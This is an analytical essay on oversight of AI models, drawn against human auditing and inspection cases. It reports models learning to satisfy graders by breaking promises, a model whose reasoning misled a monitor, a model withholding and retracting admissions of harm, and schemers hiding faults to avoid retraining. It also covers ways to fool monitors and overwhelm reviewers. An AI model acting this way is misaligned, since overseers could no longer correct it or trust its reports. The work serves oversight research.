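A fine deters an agent by taking away something it values. Developers don't know whether a model values anything they could take away, so it is doubtful that a penalty would deter it. But they can retrain the model, and if retraining reliably removed the fault, it would be better than any penalty.

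Training can also teach a model the wrong thing. During reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated process, scores the model's behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically.

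Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a training run. They trained some copies of each on invented documents indicating that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and other copies on documents indicating the reverse. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

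| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was far more likely than the early one to side with whatever it believed the grader wanted. The effect also tended to grow during training on other tasks, though its strength varied. These versions had received no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that the public used. The invented documents may also have affected more than the models' beliefs about the grader. Both sets of documents made promise-breaking rarer in the early version, probably because both repeatedly mentioned honesty.

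In one condition, the late version kept its promise 91% of the time. An overseer who saw only that result would have thought the model fairly trustworthy. Højmark and colleagues point out that good scores on alignment tests may therefore be weak evidence of how such a model behaves when nobody is grading it, or when the grader is flawed. They also warn that a model trained against bad behaviour found in a test may learn only that graders punish that behaviour in that kind of situation.

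Chile's procurement officers similarly learned to avoid the auctions that auditors checked most closely, whereas audits led Brazil's mayors to steal less. By analogy, training should help when behaving well is the easiest way to earn a high score, and backfire when guessing what the grader wants is easier. This is an inference, because Højmark and colleagues did not compare the two situations.

A model that seeks reward still responds to incentives, but perhaps only where it expects to be scored. A scheming model with goals of its own could treat retraining as a penalty, because retraining might remove those goals. That would give it a reason to behave well during checks, but also to hide anything it thought would lead to retraining, much as Iraq's leaders hid what they thought would bring more sanctions.

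### Independent checkers

Gujarat's new rules for choosing, paying and checking auditors should apply almost unchanged to the people who evaluate AI companies, since they also have employers, careers and clients. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which is close to a backcheck.

The rules apply less well when one model checks another. A monitoring model has no fee to lose, so paying it differently would achieve nothing. It can lose its independence by sharing the faults of the model it watches, or by relying on that model's account of events. If two checkers each miss 20% of violations and their errors are unrelated, only 4% of violations get past both. If the second is a copy that misses exactly what the first does, 20% still get past, and the second check takes extra computation without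 catching anything more.

Anthropic encountered the danger of relying on an agent's account when it tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. One type of monitor, which read the models' reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning convinced it that everything was simulated. Other monitors would have caught it. A persuasive bank executive can mislead an examiner in the same way, but reasoning that misleads one AI monitor could also mislead every copy of it.

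An overseer can measure such failures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a proposal to have a model attempt sabotage and see whether the company's normal oversight catches it. This resembles planting violations to find an inspector's detection rate, and it should be easier with models than with people, because a developer can ask a model to misbehave in a harmless setting. The estimated detection rate will be too high if a real schemer tries harder than a model following instructions, or uses different methods.

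### Informants and safe disclosure

Employees of an AI company can report what the company does, and the evidence on protecting and paying informants should apply to them as it does elsewhere. But a model that schemes on its own has no accomplice who could report it.

Copies might partly fill this gap. The fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognised 79% of the evidence as real, and so in effect gave useful evidence against the original. But Anthropic's researchers had asked them about isolated pieces of evidence, and the copies did not know they were contradicting another copy, so their answers are weak evidence that a scheming model would report another with the same goals. The usual ways of encouraging people to report wrongdoing offer little help, since a model has no career for a law to protect and, as far as anyone knows, no use for a reward.

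The lesson from Iraq was that an agent discloses more when an admission improves its prospects. Slight evidence suggests that models may behave similarly. Anthropic interrupted Mythos 5 at many points in the incident and asked whether its actions might be affecting real systems. The model admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when it was told that its answer was a private note the operators would not read.

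Anthropic took this as a sign that the model held back its concerns when communicating with people. The effect was modest, and a model may write more freely in a note for reasons other than fear. When the researchers asked why it was continuing if it might be doing harm, Mythos 5 withdrew its admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7%.

The researchers promised that the notes would be private, but they read them. This matters little in a single experiment, but if developers used such notes regularly and trained models on the results, later models might learn that their notes are not private. The researchers in Chile avoided a similar problem by keeping their mystery shoppers' evidence from the inspectors. A developer could likewise keep some admissions out of training, but this would help only if the model had reason to believe the developer was doing so.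 None of the studies mentioned here tested this with a model that had something to hide.

Disclosure is easier to verify with models in one respect, because developers can keep complete logs. Iraq had destroyed records, so even its true admissions were hard to confirm. But overseers still have to find the relevant logs. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents, and it later searched about 481 million transcripts for further incidents.

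### Do the human cases mislead?

One objection is that most of the evidence from human oversight doesn't apply to AI models that are more capable than their overseers. Nearly every agent in the human cases was better informed than its overseer, but very few were more capable, and an overseer who lacked expertise could usually hire an expert. If a model reasons better than any person, its overseer can't hire someone with the ability and patience to check its entire output. Rost argues that an overseer's checks may then all fail together.

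DeepMind's researchers first raised a concrete version of this worry, which Barrett and colleagues repeat. A model that programmed at a level beyond human understanding might get a harmful change past reviewers without much stealth. The successes in earlier sections are not reassuring here. Engineers in Gujarat could catch a dishonest auditor because they could return to the same chimney and measure the same gas. There may be no such measurement for research that only its author can follow.

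Many overseers failed even though they could have understood the agents they were checking. The examiners at Silicon Valley Bank knew what rising interest rates do to bonds. Madoff's investigators could have asked the depository whether his shares existed. These failures came from deference, delay and a preference for familiar questions, and overseers will still be prone to all three when the agent is cleverer.

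AI may make some of these weaknesses worse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying attention to them. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and they lose skills they no longer practise. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this last problem an irony of automation in 1983, because operators become least able to take over when they are most needed. Mitchell and colleagues are arguing a position, and much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation. But DeepMind's own tests are consistent with their argument. In one test, Barrett and colleagues report, models swayed people's decisions without detection between 35% and 56% of the time.

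Bodkin and colleagues argue that the amount of AI output will overwhelm overseers long before its difficulty does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while human reviewers were writing fewer comments per line. This is only rough evidence that reviewers are paying less attention, because fewer comments might also mean cleaner code.

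When models produce more changes than reviewers can read, the chance of catching a harmful one falls, regardless of how clever the models are. Suppose reviewers can read 500 changes a day and catch 80% of the harmful ones they read. If models produce 500 changes a day, a harmful one has an 80% chance of being caught. If they produce 5,000, the reviewers read a tenth of them and the chance falls to 8%. With the invented values used earlier for the inspection game, an agent complied only if it expected at least a 10% chance of being caught, so 8% would be too low, even though each change is as easy to understand as before.

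Both sides of this argument are partly right, because the failures probably carry over to scheming AI models, but the remedies are less certain to. If overseers are fooled by agents no cleverer than themselves, they have little reason to expect better results against cleverer ones. Most of the remedies, however, worked by supplying a fact that the overseer could already understand. This conclusion is an inference from the difference between knowing more than an overseer and being cleverer, and evidence about models that can outthink their overseers could overturn it.

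Bodkin and colleagues propose a way to notice when staff are losing their understanding of a company's research. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and ask the staff responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, work on it would stop until they could. The auditors would have to be truly independent, since KPMG's experience shows what can happen when a firm runs its own exams. Staff might also understand a design well and still miss sabotage in its details. But the audit would be useful even in the case that most worries the objectors, where no expert can follow a model's work any longer. The staff would fail, and the company would find out before it built anything further on that work.
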